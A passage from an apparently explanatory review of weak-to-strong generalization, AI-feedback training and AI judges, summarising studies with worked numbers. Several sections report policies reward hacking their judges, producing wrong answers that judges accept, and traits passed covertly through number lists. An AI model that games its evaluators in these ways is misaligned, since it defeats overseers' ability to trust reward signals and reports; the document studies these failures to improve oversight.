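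The misfit is useful because measuring it doesn't require true labels. In tests on synthetic and real data, Charikar and colleagues found that it closely matched the gain. But if the student can't represent the whole truth, part of the misfit is correct information from the supervisor that the student failed to learn, so a large misfit doesn't guarantee a gain. In *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) extended the result to classification, which most of the language experiments use.

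### Choosing among several supervisors

Developers often have several possible supervisors and pick the most accurate. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show that this can be the wrong choice, because a supervisor's usefulness depends on the errors that remain after the student has filtered them. Here are two supervisors for a student with A = 0:

| | Error the student can represent | Error it cannot | Supervisor's risk | Student's risk |
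|---|---|---|---|---|
| First supervisor | 1 | 5 | 26 | 1 |
| Second supervisor | 3 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

The first supervisor is much less accurate but produces a much better student. Blending the two supervisors' labels doesn't solve the problem if the developer picks the blend with the most accurate labels. If the representable errors have the same direction, that blend is 21 percent first supervisor and 79 percent second. A student trained on it has a risk of 6.7, compared with 1 for a student trained on the first supervisor alone. Li and Cai prove that the ratio between the two risks, after subtracting A from each, can be arbitrarily large.

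They also prove that unlabeled data cannot always reveal which supervisor to use. In their example, each input consists of three coin tosses, u, z and v, each worth +1 or −1, and the student can use u and z but not v. One supervisor answers 2u + z + v and the other −2u + z − v. The truth is either ½u + v or the exact opposite. The inputs, the labels and the trained students are identical in both cases, but the right decision is not:

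| | Truth is ½u + v | Truth is −½u − v |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of the first supervisor | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Risk of its student | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Best weight for the first supervisor in a blend | 5/8 | 3/8 |

Training on the first supervisor's labels produces a student worse than that supervisor if the first truth holds, and a better one if the second holds. Neither more unlabeled inputs nor studying how the supervisors disagree would show which truth holds.

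A modest number of true labels can be enough to choose a good blend of the supervisors' labels. The number needed grows with the number of supervisors, regardless of how many features the student has. In this model, training a student on blended labels gives the same result as training one student on each supervisor's labels and blending the students. A developer with few true labels can therefore train one student per supervisor and use the true labels to compare the students.

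Li and Cai's results cover squared error and students that are linear in their labels, and all their experiments are synthetic. In one simulation, a supervisor's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.70 with its value to the student when the errors had no structure, but only 0.34 when the errors were structured. They leave open whether the two differ this much in practice.

### Supervisors that rely on misleading cues

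A supervisor may learn a cue that usually accompanies the right answer, such as water behind a seabird. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied what a student learns from such a supervisor's labels in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* The important numbers are the shares of minority examples, which break the pattern (such as seabirds on land), in the supervisor's training data and in the data it labels for the student.

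In their model, if the two shares are equal, the student always improves on its supervisor, given enough labels. If the shares differ, the gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference, and the student can end up worse than its supervisor however many labels it gets.

The reason is similar to why a line fitted to data is most reliable near the data's average. The supervisor's errors on the two groups tend to offset each other when the groups occur in the proportions it trained on. In the simplest case, the student cannot represent the cue as the supervisor does, so it learns the supervisor's average behavior over the student's own data. If the groups occur in different proportions in that data, the errors no longer offset each other and the student learns the remaining error.

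For example, suppose the supervisor's training data had a minority share of 40 percent, and the test data are evenly split. With one set of values for the strength and complexity of the cue, Liu and colleagues' formulas give these relative risks:

| | Relative risk |
|---|---|
| Supervisor | 2.25 |
| Student, 10% minority in its data | 3.25 |
| Student, 40% minority | 1.00 |
| Student, 50% minority | 1.25 |

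The student with 10 percent performs worse than its supervisor. The student with evenly split data performs slightly worse than the one whose data match the supervisor's, even though the test data are also evenly split.

Liu and colleagues tested the theory on four sets of images, including birds on land or water and cats and dogs indoors or outdoors. They used pairs of pretrained vision models and trained only the last layer of each. Students gained more from a supervisor trained on balanced data as their own data became more balanced. But when the supervisor had been trained on the original unbalanced data, students gained most if their data were equally unbalanced, and gained less as the researchers added minority examples. Balancing the student's data therefore does not reliably correct for a biased supervisor.

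One remedy is to train the student a second time, using only the examples on which it is most confident, and to replace the usual loss, −ln p, with (1 − p^q)/q. Here p is the probability the student gives to the supervisor's label, and q is a setting between 0 and 1. If p is 0.01, the usual loss is 4.6, but the new loss with q = 0.7 is 1.4. The new loss therefore pushes the student less strongly toward labels it considers very unlikely.

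The method improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of dataset, minority shares and model pair. The mean relative improvement per dataset ranged from 4 to 12 percent. On the worst-served group, the improvement was 21 percent for the bird images and 4 and 8 percent for two other datasets. When the supervisor's data was unbalanced and the student's was balanced, selecting confident examples mattered more than the new loss, in part because it removed many minority examples, which brought the student's minority share closer to the supervisor's. A developer using the method for fairness would want to check the minority group separately.

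### Corrections that overtraining undoes

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) explains how a student can correct its supervisor's labels and later lose the correction. In the paper's model, some examples contain an easy clue to the right answer, some a hard clue and some both, along with noise. The supervisor is a linear network that can use only the easy clues, so it guesses when an example has only a hard one. Such examples made up 30 percent of the simulation, and the supervisor was right 85 percent of the time overall.

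The student is a nonlinear network that can use both kinds of clue. It learns the hard clues from examples that contain both kinds, which the supervisor labels correctly using the easy clue. It can then give the right answer where the supervisor guessed. Oh and colleagues prove that, with abundant data, there is a point early in training when the student answers every training example correctly, including the mislabeled ones.

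In simulations with 20,000 labels, further training undid this. The student fitted more and more of the wrong labels, and its accuracy on new examples fell. Oh and colleagues observed this decline but did not prove that it has to happen. Their explanation is that an example affects the student in proportion to how badly the student fits its label. Once the student gives the true answer 95 percent probability, a wrongly labeled example has 19 times the effect of a correctly labeled one (0.95 versus 0.05). The mislabeled hard examples then dominate the training, and the student begins to forget the hard clues.

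The decline depends on the amount of data. The student ended up fitting all its labels whether it had 2,000 or 75, but it beat its supervisor only with 2,000. Another test used modified images of handwritten digits, with dimmed digits as the hard clues. The student was 1.4 points worse than its supervisor with 500 labels, 2.4 points better with 1,000, and 0.7 points better with 2,500. Accuracy varied between runs by 1 to 4 points, so this rise and fall is only suggestive.

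Early stopping is the obvious precaution against copied errors, but it is hard to know when to stop. On the language tasks of Burns and colleagues, using true labels to choose the stopping point raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by 15 points. Using the supervisor's labels raised it by only 5. A student that copies the supervisor's errors scores higher against the supervisor's labels, so choosing the stopping point by that score tends to end training too late.

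### From linear students to language models

The projection formula assumes that the student's features stay fixed while it learns how to weight them, but fine-tuning a whole language model changes the features too. The linear classifiers described earlier became more accurate after the model had learned from weak labels, which shows that its features had changed. The division between errors the student can and cannot represent is therefore less clear in a language model.

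If it did apply, it would often predict no gain, because a large model can probably represent almost anything a smaller one can, including its biases. In that case Qe is zero and the student copies its supervisor exactly. Burns and colleagues similarly argue that ordinary fine-tuning on unlimited data should lead to perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. Yet their students did improve on their supervisors, so something else must have kept out some of the errors.

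*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three explanations from earlier theory for why a student may not copy all of its supervisor's errors. The student may have greater capacity than its supervisor, its training may penalize complicated solutions more heavily, or training may stop before it has learned all the errors. The last two can apply even if the student can represent every error, because some errors take longer to learn than others.

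Li and Cai's framework includes early stopping, which can limit how much of the supervisor's error the student copies. Suppose each training step closes 10 percent of the remaining distance in one direction and 1 percent in another. The supervisor's error has size 3 in the fast direction and 4 in the slow one, and everything the student needs to learn about the truth lies in fast directions. After 50 steps, the student has copied 99 percent of the fast error but only 39 percent of the slow one, so its risk is about 11. After 500 steps, it has copied 99 percent of both, and its risk is almost 25, the same as the supervisor's.

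How quickly a student learns an error also explains some results better than the student's capacity does. Larger students copied fewer errors even though they could represent more of them, and they quickly copied errors on the longest questions because length is easy to detect. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* cites experiments by Busbridge and colleagues in which adding supervisor-labeled examples eventually ended the student's gain over the supervisor, even when the student had far more capacity. None of these experiments measured how quickly a language model learns each kind of error, so the explanation remains a plausible extension of the linear theory.

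Simple, consistent biases may be the most likely to pass through. A strong model can easily detect a supervisor's preference for long answers or a favorite phrase, and may learn it almost exactly. The strong model is less likely to copy the scattered mistakes a weaker supervisor makes on questions that are too hard for it.

The gains in these experiments may therefore be larger than those to expect with human supervisors. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so human errors may be much easier for them to predict than a small model's errors. Burns and colleagues suggest testing this by having third graders supervise a strong model and checking whether the results are similar.

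## Training on feedback from another AI

Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often have an AI model compare answers instead. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical account of preference training, describes RLAIF as replacing the probability that a person prefers one answer to another with the probability that an AI model does.

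Replacing human raters with an AI can introduce blind spots that the humans do not have, such as the preference for flattery that Bharadwaj and colleagues found in AI judges but not in people. If an AI judge preferred the flattering answer 80 percent of the time, a reward model that matched this preference would score that answer about 1.4 points higher. Replacing the human raters can also remove a flaw that came from them.

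### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained a chat assistant at Anthropic without human labels for harmfulness. They still used about 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness. For harmlessness, they wrote 16 principles and had a model apply them.

An assistant first answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, criticized each reply based on a principle, and rewrote it. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the rewritten replies. This model then wrote two replies to each prompt, and another model chose the one that better fit a randomly drawn principle. The researchers trained the reward model for reinforcement learning on about 183,000 of these choices, mixed with the human comparisons.

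In Anthropic's earlier work, crowdworkers tended to reward evasive replies to harmful prompts, and the assistants trained on their choices gave canned refusals such as "I can't answer that". The assistant trained on AI feedback was almost never evasive and usually explained its objections. The AI feedback may not account for all of this improvement, because the rewritten replies from the first stage were already rarely evasive.

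After too much training, the new assistant also became overly harsh or added stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of its replies to hostile prompts. The researchers reworded some principles to discourage accusatory replies, and the samples they read seemed better. With human raters, the same correction would have required new instructions and a new round of labeling.

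The judge's overconfidence also affected the policy. When the judge reasoned before choosing, its stated probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1, and the trained assistant gave more extreme replies. The researchers got better results when they limited the probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent, which kept the direction of each choice but greatly reduced its strength. A reward model has to score the two replies 4.6 points apart to match a 99 percent preference, but only 0.4 points apart to match a 60 percent preference.

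### AI and human raters compared

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared human feedback with AI feedback. They trained policies from PaLM 2 XS, the smallest of three versions of a Google language model, using reward models based on either human choices or the choices of the much larger PaLM 2 L. Human evaluators compared the policies' answers with each other and with those of the starting model.

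| Share of comparisons won | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback against the starting model | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback against the starting model | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback against human feedback | 50% | 52% |

None of the differences between AI and human feedback in the table was statistically significant. On prompts that invited harmful replies, evaluators rated as harmless 88 percent of replies from the model trained with AI feedback, 76 percent from the model trained with human feedback, and 64 percent from the starting model.

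Lee and colleagues also varied the size of the model that labeled the summaries. They showed each model every pair of summaries in both orders and recorded how often it chose the same position both times, which means the order decided its choice.

| Labeler | Agreement with human choices | Chose the same position in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L | 78.0% | 18% |
| PaLM 2 S | 73.8% | 21% |
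| PaLM 2 XS | 62.7% | 56% |

For training, the researchers averaged the labeler's probabilities over both orders of the two summaries. If a labeler always gives the second summary a 90 percent chance of being better, each summary gets 10 percent in one order and 90 percent in the other, which averages to 50 percent. This removes the position preference but leaves no information about which summary is better.

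Much of the inaccuracy of PaLM 2 XS, the smallest labeler, may be lost information of this kind. If labels for the order-dependent pairs agree with people half the time, labels for the remaining pairs must agree 79 percent of the time for PaLM 2 XS and 84 percent for PaLM 2 L, a gap of 5 points instead of 15. This could help explain why training with PaLM 2 XS as the labeler worked almost as well as training with PaLM 2 L. Evaluators preferred the resulting policies' summaries to the starting model's 68 and 71 percent of the time, respectively, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

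In another experiment, the starting policy scored answers from 1 to 10 during training, with no separate reward model. Evaluators preferred the trained policy's dialogue 66 percent of the time. A model can therefore improve under its own judgment, at least according to human ratings.

### What a win rate can hide

A win rate combines every quality that evaluators notice into one number, so two policies can have the same win rate and different flaws. When Lee and colleagues read the summaries, they found that the policy trained on human feedback sometimes invented plausible details where the one trained on AI feedback did not. The policy trained on AI feedback sometimes wrote run-on sentences, and several of its summaries ended with "How do I get over this?", a question that was not in the original post. A blind rating of 70 examples showed no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or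 coherence, so these patterns may not be general.

A rare but serious flaw barely changes a win rate. Suppose training causes a policy to invent a fact in 4 percent of its summaries, and evaluators notice the invention in half of those summaries and always prefer the alternative when they notice. A win rate of 71 percent would fall to 69.6 percent. With 700 comparisons, chance alone typically moves a win rate by 1.7 points, which is more than this 1.4-point drop.

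Evaluators may also prefer outputs that have the flaw. Both kinds of feedback made summaries longer, from an average of 132 characters to more than 160. A statistical adjustment for length lowered the win rates against the starting model from 71 to 59 percent for AI feedback and from 73 to 61 percent for human feedback. Both policies still improved, but the unadjusted figures overstated the gain by about 12 points.

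A tie between AI and human feedback therefore shows that people liked the two policies about equally. To find out whether a particular blind spot passed through, researchers would have to measure the affected quality itself in both policies.

### Judging and authoring

*Constitutional AI* used models both to write examples for the policy to imitate and to choose between the policy's own replies. Written examples can add something new to a policy, but choosing between its replies can only make its existing answers more or less common.

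Suppose an AI model wrongly treats 3,000 milligrams as the right dose of a medicine, and the starting policy gives that dose in one answer in 10,000. If the AI model wrote the training examples, every example on the subject would include the wrong dose, and the policy would learn it directly. If it instead judged the policy's answers in groups of eight, it could reward the wrong dose only when the policy happened to give it, which would be in about one group in 1,250. The judge would have much more influence over qualities that vary from answer to answer, such as tone and length.

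In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) compared using an AI to write training answers with using one to judge the trained model's answers. A common recipe at the time was to fine-tune a model on GPT-3.5's answers and then train it on the preferences of GPT-4, a stronger model. The second step often raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points, but fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers alone worked as well or better for every base model they tried. Much of the apparent benefit of feedback came from using a stronger model to judge answers than to write them.

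The comparison does not completely separate the roles, because the feedback step included some imitation. In each pair that GPT-4 judged, one answer came from the author model and the other from the policy. When GPT-4 preferred the author model's answer, training pushed the policy toward text it had not written. Sharma and colleagues chose this design because it produced better policies than pairs in which the policy wrote both answers.

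GPT-4 also evaluated the policy, so the evaluation could not reveal a blind spot that the policy had acquired from GPT-4's judgments or from text GPT-4 had written.

### Traits in unrelated text

A model can pass traits to another model through text in which a reader would not find them. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed every continuation that contained anything other than numbers and fine-tuned a second model on the rest. The second model sometimes became more likely to name the cat as its favorite animal. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning and found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and for a few animals in the open model Qwen2.5-7B.

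The effect seems fragile, at least in open models. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with different settings of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the model instead of all its parameters. One setting, the rank, determines the add-on's size. Before training, 8.9 percent of Qwen's answers about favorite animals mentioned wolves. After training on numbers from a model that favored wolves, the share was 50 percent at rank 32, but only 22 percent at ranks 16 and 256. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all of the model's parameters.

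It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. At rank 32, the share fell to 13 percent when the test omitted the training system prompt. OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works, so it is unclear whether this explanation applies to the GPT models.

A judge can pass on such traits too. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had an ordinary copy of Qwen2.5-7B write the number lists. The judge was a second copy, which was told that it loved a certain animal. The researchers calculated how much this instruction raised the probability of each list, then trained the first copy to prefer the list with the largest increase over the one with the smallest. With a cat-loving judge, the trained model's preference for cats rose by 5.5 points compared with a control. When the researchers reversed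 the labels, it fell by 7.9 points. The effect was weaker for pandas.

Subtracting the neutral judge's score isolates the bias, whereas a real judge's score would mix it with everything else that affects the score. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used the judge's full score, without this subtraction, as the reward in GRPO. Two small models wrote lists of numbers or invented syllables, and each list's reward was the probability assigned to it by a judge biased toward a particular animal. To cancel changes unrelated to the animal, Kim and Choi compared each run with one whose judge was biased toward a different animal.

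The researchers detected a shift toward the judge's animal in 17 of 48 combinations of model, judge, type of list and pair of animals. The shifts were small: a typical one made the name of the judge's animal about 7 percent more likely relative to the other animal's, and in several combinations the model's actual answers did not measurably change. The shift disappeared when they removed only the part of the reward that differed between the two judges.

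Judges of syllables favored lists that shared letters with their animal's name, and judges of numbers favored larger or smaller numbers depending on the animal. They did not hide messages in their scores. Rewarding those lists changed parameters that the model also uses when it talks about animals. So although judges can only select among the answers they score, their choices can change the policy's behavior on subjects that never come up in training, as in the earlier experiments where training on one kind of prompt affected another.

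Kim and Choi also report that judges that preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers passed these dispositions on in some settings. However, most AI judges assess quality, and neither team's main experiments tested whether traits transfer as easily through such assessments.

### Judges that resemble the policy

Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family than the policy. A judge from the policy's own family may also favor the policy's style and miss the mistakes the policy makes.

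There is evidence that AI judges favor related models. Fein and colleagues found that reward models score answers higher or lower when they resemble the writing of particular language models. The method that had worked for length bias did not remove this one. They also cite a study in which reward models ranked answers from their own lineage slightly higher. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues found that AI judges favor models similar to themselves. *Preference Leakage* (Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem in which a judge favors student models trained on text from the judge or a related model.

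A judge's preference for the policy's style matters less in GRPO than these findings suggest, because all the answers in a group come from the same policy and a bonus for a style they share cancels out. The bias affects training only to the extent that some answers are more typical of the model family than others. It matters more when the judge compares the policy's answers with another model's, as in the pairs that Sharma and colleagues used, or when it evaluates the finished policy.

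Mistakes that a policy shares with its AI judge do not cancel out. Suppose a policy writes eight answers to a question, of which four are right, three contain a mistake common in its model family, and one contains a different mistake. The table shows each answer's advantage under three judges.

| | Judge without flaws | Judge that also accepts the common mistake | Judge that accepts only the common mistake |
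|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers (4) | +0.94 | +0.35 | −0.72 |
| Common mistake (3) | −0.94 | +0.35 | +1.21 |
| Other mistake (1) | −0.94 | −2.47 | −0.72 |

A judge that overlooks a common mistake reinforces it as strongly as the right answer, while a judge that makes the mistake itself penalizes the right answer. The second case resembles Zhu and Kang's experiment, which used a model's own wrong answers as the answer key. Lee and colleagues saw improvement when a model scored its own dialogue, but that does not rule out this kind of damage, because the overall win rate can rise while shared mistakes remain.

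A judge from another company may still share the trained model's blind spots. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated among nine models from seven families. The average correlation was 0.44 between models in the same family and 0.39 between models in different families. The three most correlated pairs were all cross-family, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

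In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that the errors of smaller open models were less correlated within families than between them on one dataset, but more correlated on another. They also cite Goel and colleagues' finding that the mistakes of different models become more similar as the models become more capable. Developers therefore need to measure which mistakes a judge shares with the policy, because they cannot infer this from who made the models.

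### Averaging several judges

Developers can also combine several judges. Suppose three judges all give 2 extra points for confident wording, and each also gives 3 extra points for a feature the others ignore. The table shows the bonus for an answer with each feature, and two ways to combine the scores.

| Feature of the answer | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
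| Confident wording | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Lists | +3 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Jargon | 0 | +3 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Flattery | 0 | 0 | +3 | +1 | 0 |
| Lists, jargon and flattery | +3 | +3 | +3 | +3 | +3 |

Averaging the three supervisors' scores cuts each separate bias to a third but leaves the shared one unchanged, so confident wording becomes the most rewarded single feature. Using the lowest score removes a separate bias completely when it occurs alone. A policy that learns to combine lists, jargon and flattery still earns the full 3 points under either rule.

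In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein and colleagues found that combining the scores of several reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because the models often made similar errors. Groups of models that were pretrained separately worked better than groups that differed only in their fine-tuning.

A standard formula expresses how much information correlated judges provide. If n judges have errors of equal variance σ² and each pair of judges has an error correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

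σ² (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of m independent judges would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391 on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, so they provided 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. With the same correlation, a hundred judges would provide 2.5, and adding more could never raise the total above 2.6. On RewardBench, a test in which judges choose the better of two answers, the nine provided 1.99. These results are the source of the widely repeated estimate that nine leading AI judges are worth about two votes.

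Kohli compared the nine judges' answers with the majority view of 100 people on each of 1,000 questions. All nine were wrong on 51 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The judges' majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, barely above the best single judge's 71.8 percent, while independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94 percent. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 percent of such gaps, and having the judges reason before answering made their errors more alike.

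Some of these questions are ambiguous, so a judge's "error" may be a reasonable minority view. But even on questions where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the nine judges counted for only 2.7 independent votes.

Hossain and colleagues found stronger correlations among newer models. The table shows results for 400 RewardBench pairs. Its last column shows majority accuracy on 300 pairs from a safety dataset.

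| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective votes | Majority accuracy | Majority accuracy (safety) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 small open models | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% | 68.0% |
| These 3 and 3 Gemini models | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% | 67.3% |
| All 11 models | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% | 71.3% |

The three leading models and the small open ones shared few errors, so combining them in a mixed panel doubled the number of effective votes. But on RewardBench, the mixed panel was less accurate than the three leading models alone, because the small models were wrong so often. On the safety pairs, where the leading models had little advantage, the mixed panel was the most accurate.

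The effective number of votes only roughly predicts what a policy will learn. Judges may err together on scattered hard questions, which gives the policy no general pattern to exploit. They may also have nearly independent errors overall but share one bias that the policy can exploit everywhere. Hossain and colleagues also found that when errors were concentrated in a subgroup of judges, the average correlation could fall even as majority decisions became less reliable.

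A developer can estimate the benefit more directly from exposure. The earlier pattern fooled the judge 90 percent of the time and earned 1.2 rewards per step. Suppose the developer adds two judges that each accept the pattern 5 percent of the time, and requires a majority. If the three judges err independently, they accept the pattern 9 percent of the time, and it earns 0.11 rewards per step. If the new judges instead share the first judge's weakness, the exposure hardly changes.

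Gupta and Joshi report that neither of the two studies of combined judges in their survey tested the combination in reinforcement learning. They also cite acceptance rates suggesting that a majority vote can be worse than a single judge. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted empty answers, such as a single symbol or a stock opening phrase, 81 percent of the time, Qwen2.5-72B 67 percent and GPT-4o 15 percent. Even if their errors were independent, a majority of the three would accept about 60 percent of these answers, four times as many as GPT-4o alone.

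## Whether a better judge trains a better policy

A developer can switch to a better judge instead of adding more judges. Lee and colleagues found that a much larger labeler made little difference to summaries, but the effects were large in other experiments that changed the judge and kept the policy, prompts and training method fixed.

### Larger reward models

In the gold-standard experiments described earlier, Gao and colleagues trained reward models of different sizes on the same 90,000 comparisons, then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

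gold score = d (α − β ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The coefficient α describes the early gain, and β how quickly further training turns that gain into a loss. One value of α fitted reward models of every size, while β was smaller for larger ones. Most of the benefit of a larger reward model therefore appears late in training.

The curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold score is β · exp(α/β − 1). Suppose α is 1. If β is 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36, at a KL divergence of 7.4. If β is 0.4, it peaks at 1.79, at a KL divergence of 20. Reducing β by a fifth therefore lets the policy move almost three times as far in KL divergence before it gets worse, and raises the best score by about a third.

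More data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as much data improved the results, but making four passes through the same data was no better than making one. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from training than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

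Gao and colleagues also worked out what would happen if a reward model's score were the gold score plus independent noise. If the gold score and the noise were normally distributed with equal variance, the gold score would rise by half a point for each extra point of reward and would never fall. It did fall in the experiments, so the reward models' errors must have been more than noise of this kind.

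### AI judges of school mathematics

Wang compared different judges in the grade-school math experiments mentioned in the first section. The judges were ordinary chat models, and they judged two small Qwen2.5 policies without seeing the correct answers.

Wang measured a judge's skill as the probability that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. For each pairing, Wang also set a threshold that 80 percent of right answers passed before training, and tracked the share of wrong answers that passed it. The depth of fooling is the rise in that share divided by the largest possible rise. For example, with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, 16 percent of the smaller policy's wrong answers passed at first and 47 percent passed later, so the depth is (47 − 16) / (100 − 16), or 37 percent.

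The table shows the main results. The smaller policy solved 33 percent of the test problems before training and the larger one 61 percent.

| Policy | Judge | Skill | Wrong answers passed at the start | Depth of fooling | Test answers accepted, before → after | Accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 45% | 98% | 68 → 100% | 9% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 27% | 82% | 57 → 91% | 25% |
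| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 16% | 37% | 47 → 58% | 33% |
| 0.5B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 28% | 67% | 60 → 88% | 30% |
| 0.5B | OLMo-2 7B | 0.83 | 27% | 85% | 59 → 94% | 21% |
| 0.5B | (correct answers) | | | | | 32% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.68 | 56% | 97% | 78 → 99% | 43% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.81 | 36% | 65% | 69 → 90% | 59% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.87 | 22% | 41% | 66 → 78% | 61% |
| 1.5B | (correct answers) | | | | | 65% |

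No judge clearly improved accuracy, but better judges did less damage. With the best judge, both policies' accuracy stayed about the same, while with the weakest, the smaller policy's accuracy fell 24 points.

Random errors cannot explain the declines. At the start of training with the weakest judge in the table and the smaller policy, 80 percent of right answers and 45 percent of wrong ones passed the threshold, so J was 0.35. Random errors at that level would have slowed learning without reversing it. The policy learned to give wrong answers that this judge accepts. By the last 50 steps, 99 percent of wrong answers passed, and J was close to zero.

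Accuracy during training overstated how much the policies improved. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the accuracy of randomly sampled answers rose by 13 points for the smaller policy and 23 for the larger one within 50 steps. But when the policies gave their most likely answer to each problem, accuracy changed by 0.4 and 3.5 points, neither clearly different from zero. Training had mostly made the policies choose their most likely answer more often. The same happened early in the runs with correct rewards.

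### The judge's skill or its lead over the policy

A judge might be hard to fool because it is good at the task, or because it is better at the task than the policy. In the second case, a judge that works today will fail once policies become as good at the task as it is.

Wang defined the lead as the log-odds of the judge's skill minus the log-odds of the policy's accuracy, and chose in advance two pairs of runs for which the skill and lead explanations predict different results. In the first pair, the 3-billion-parameter judge had a lead of 2.4 over the smaller policy, and the more skilled 7-billion-parameter judge had a lead of 1.5 over the larger policy. If the lead decides, the first judge should last at least as long as the second. It reached a depth of 50 percent at about step 26, compared with step 90 for the second. The other pair also supported the skill explanation, with the two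 runs reaching that depth at steps 19 and 37.

Across the 12 combinations of policy and judge, the depth of fooling had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's skill and −0.30 with its lead. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from −0.95 to 0.00, so these results do not clearly show that skill has the stronger correlation. With only two policies, the lead is the log-odds of skill minus one of two constants, so the two measures mostly rise and fall together. The 12 combinations also reuse the same judges and policies, which makes them less informative than 12 independent experiments.

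The design also hardly covers the case that worries people most, a judge weaker than its policy. Wang cites Kenton and colleagues, who found that judge hacking was worst in that case. Only one of Wang's judges, Qwen3-0.6B, was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did. It was fooled to a depth of 98 percent, but the comparison judge was already at 97 percent, which left almost no room for a worse result.

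Skill before training also leaves a lot unexplained. On the larger policy's answers, Qwen3-0.6B and the 3-billion-parameter Llama judge both had a skill of 0.70, yet the depth of fooling was 98 percent for one and 80 percent for the other. Wang looked for a better predictor and found one that worked very well on the first eight combinations. In a blind test on three new judges, it ranked two of the three pairs correctly, while skill got all three right. Three judges are too few to decide between the predictors, since a random ranking would get all three pairs right one time in six.

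Wang showed a Llama judge the wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges. Answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge rarely fooled the Llama judge, but those that had fooled the two larger Qwen judges sometimes did. This suggests that the errors a better judge misses may also be harder for other judges to catch, but the evidence is weak because some of the supposedly wrong answers that fooled the largest Qwen judge were actually correct.

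### Judges that reason before scoring

In their study of reasoning judges, Liu and colleagues found that judges with similar scores on fixed data can train very different policies. Their judges were Qwen3 models of several sizes, and they trained policies against each one for up to 1,200 steps. In the table, 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at chance level.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Result of training |
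|---|---|---|
| 14B, scores immediately | 87.8 | reward hacking |
| 14B, scores immediately, using criteria written by the gold judge | 89.7 | reward hacking |
| 4B, reasons first, learned from the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | high gold scores |
| 8B, reasons first, learned from the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | high gold scores |
| 4B, reasons first, learned only from the gold judge's scores | 85.1 | reward hacking |
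| 8B, reasons first, learned only from the gold judge's scores | 86.0 | reward hacking |

Training against the judge with the highest agreement led to reward hacking, while training against one of the lowest-ranked judges produced policies that the gold judge rated highly. Judge size had a smaller effect. Among judges that scored immediately, larger ones delayed the hacking and allowed a higher peak, but every policy trained against them eventually exploited its judge.

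The high gold scores rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then rose sharply. As the first section described, one of these policies earned its scores with answers that the gold judge wrongly rated as excellent. GPT-4.1 also overrated this policy's answers as the judge in Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark with different questions and a different scoring method. On creative writing, GPT-4.1 rated the 8-billion-parameter policy's answers above those of the benchmark's reference model about 90 percent of the time, which placed the policy above Gemini 2.5.

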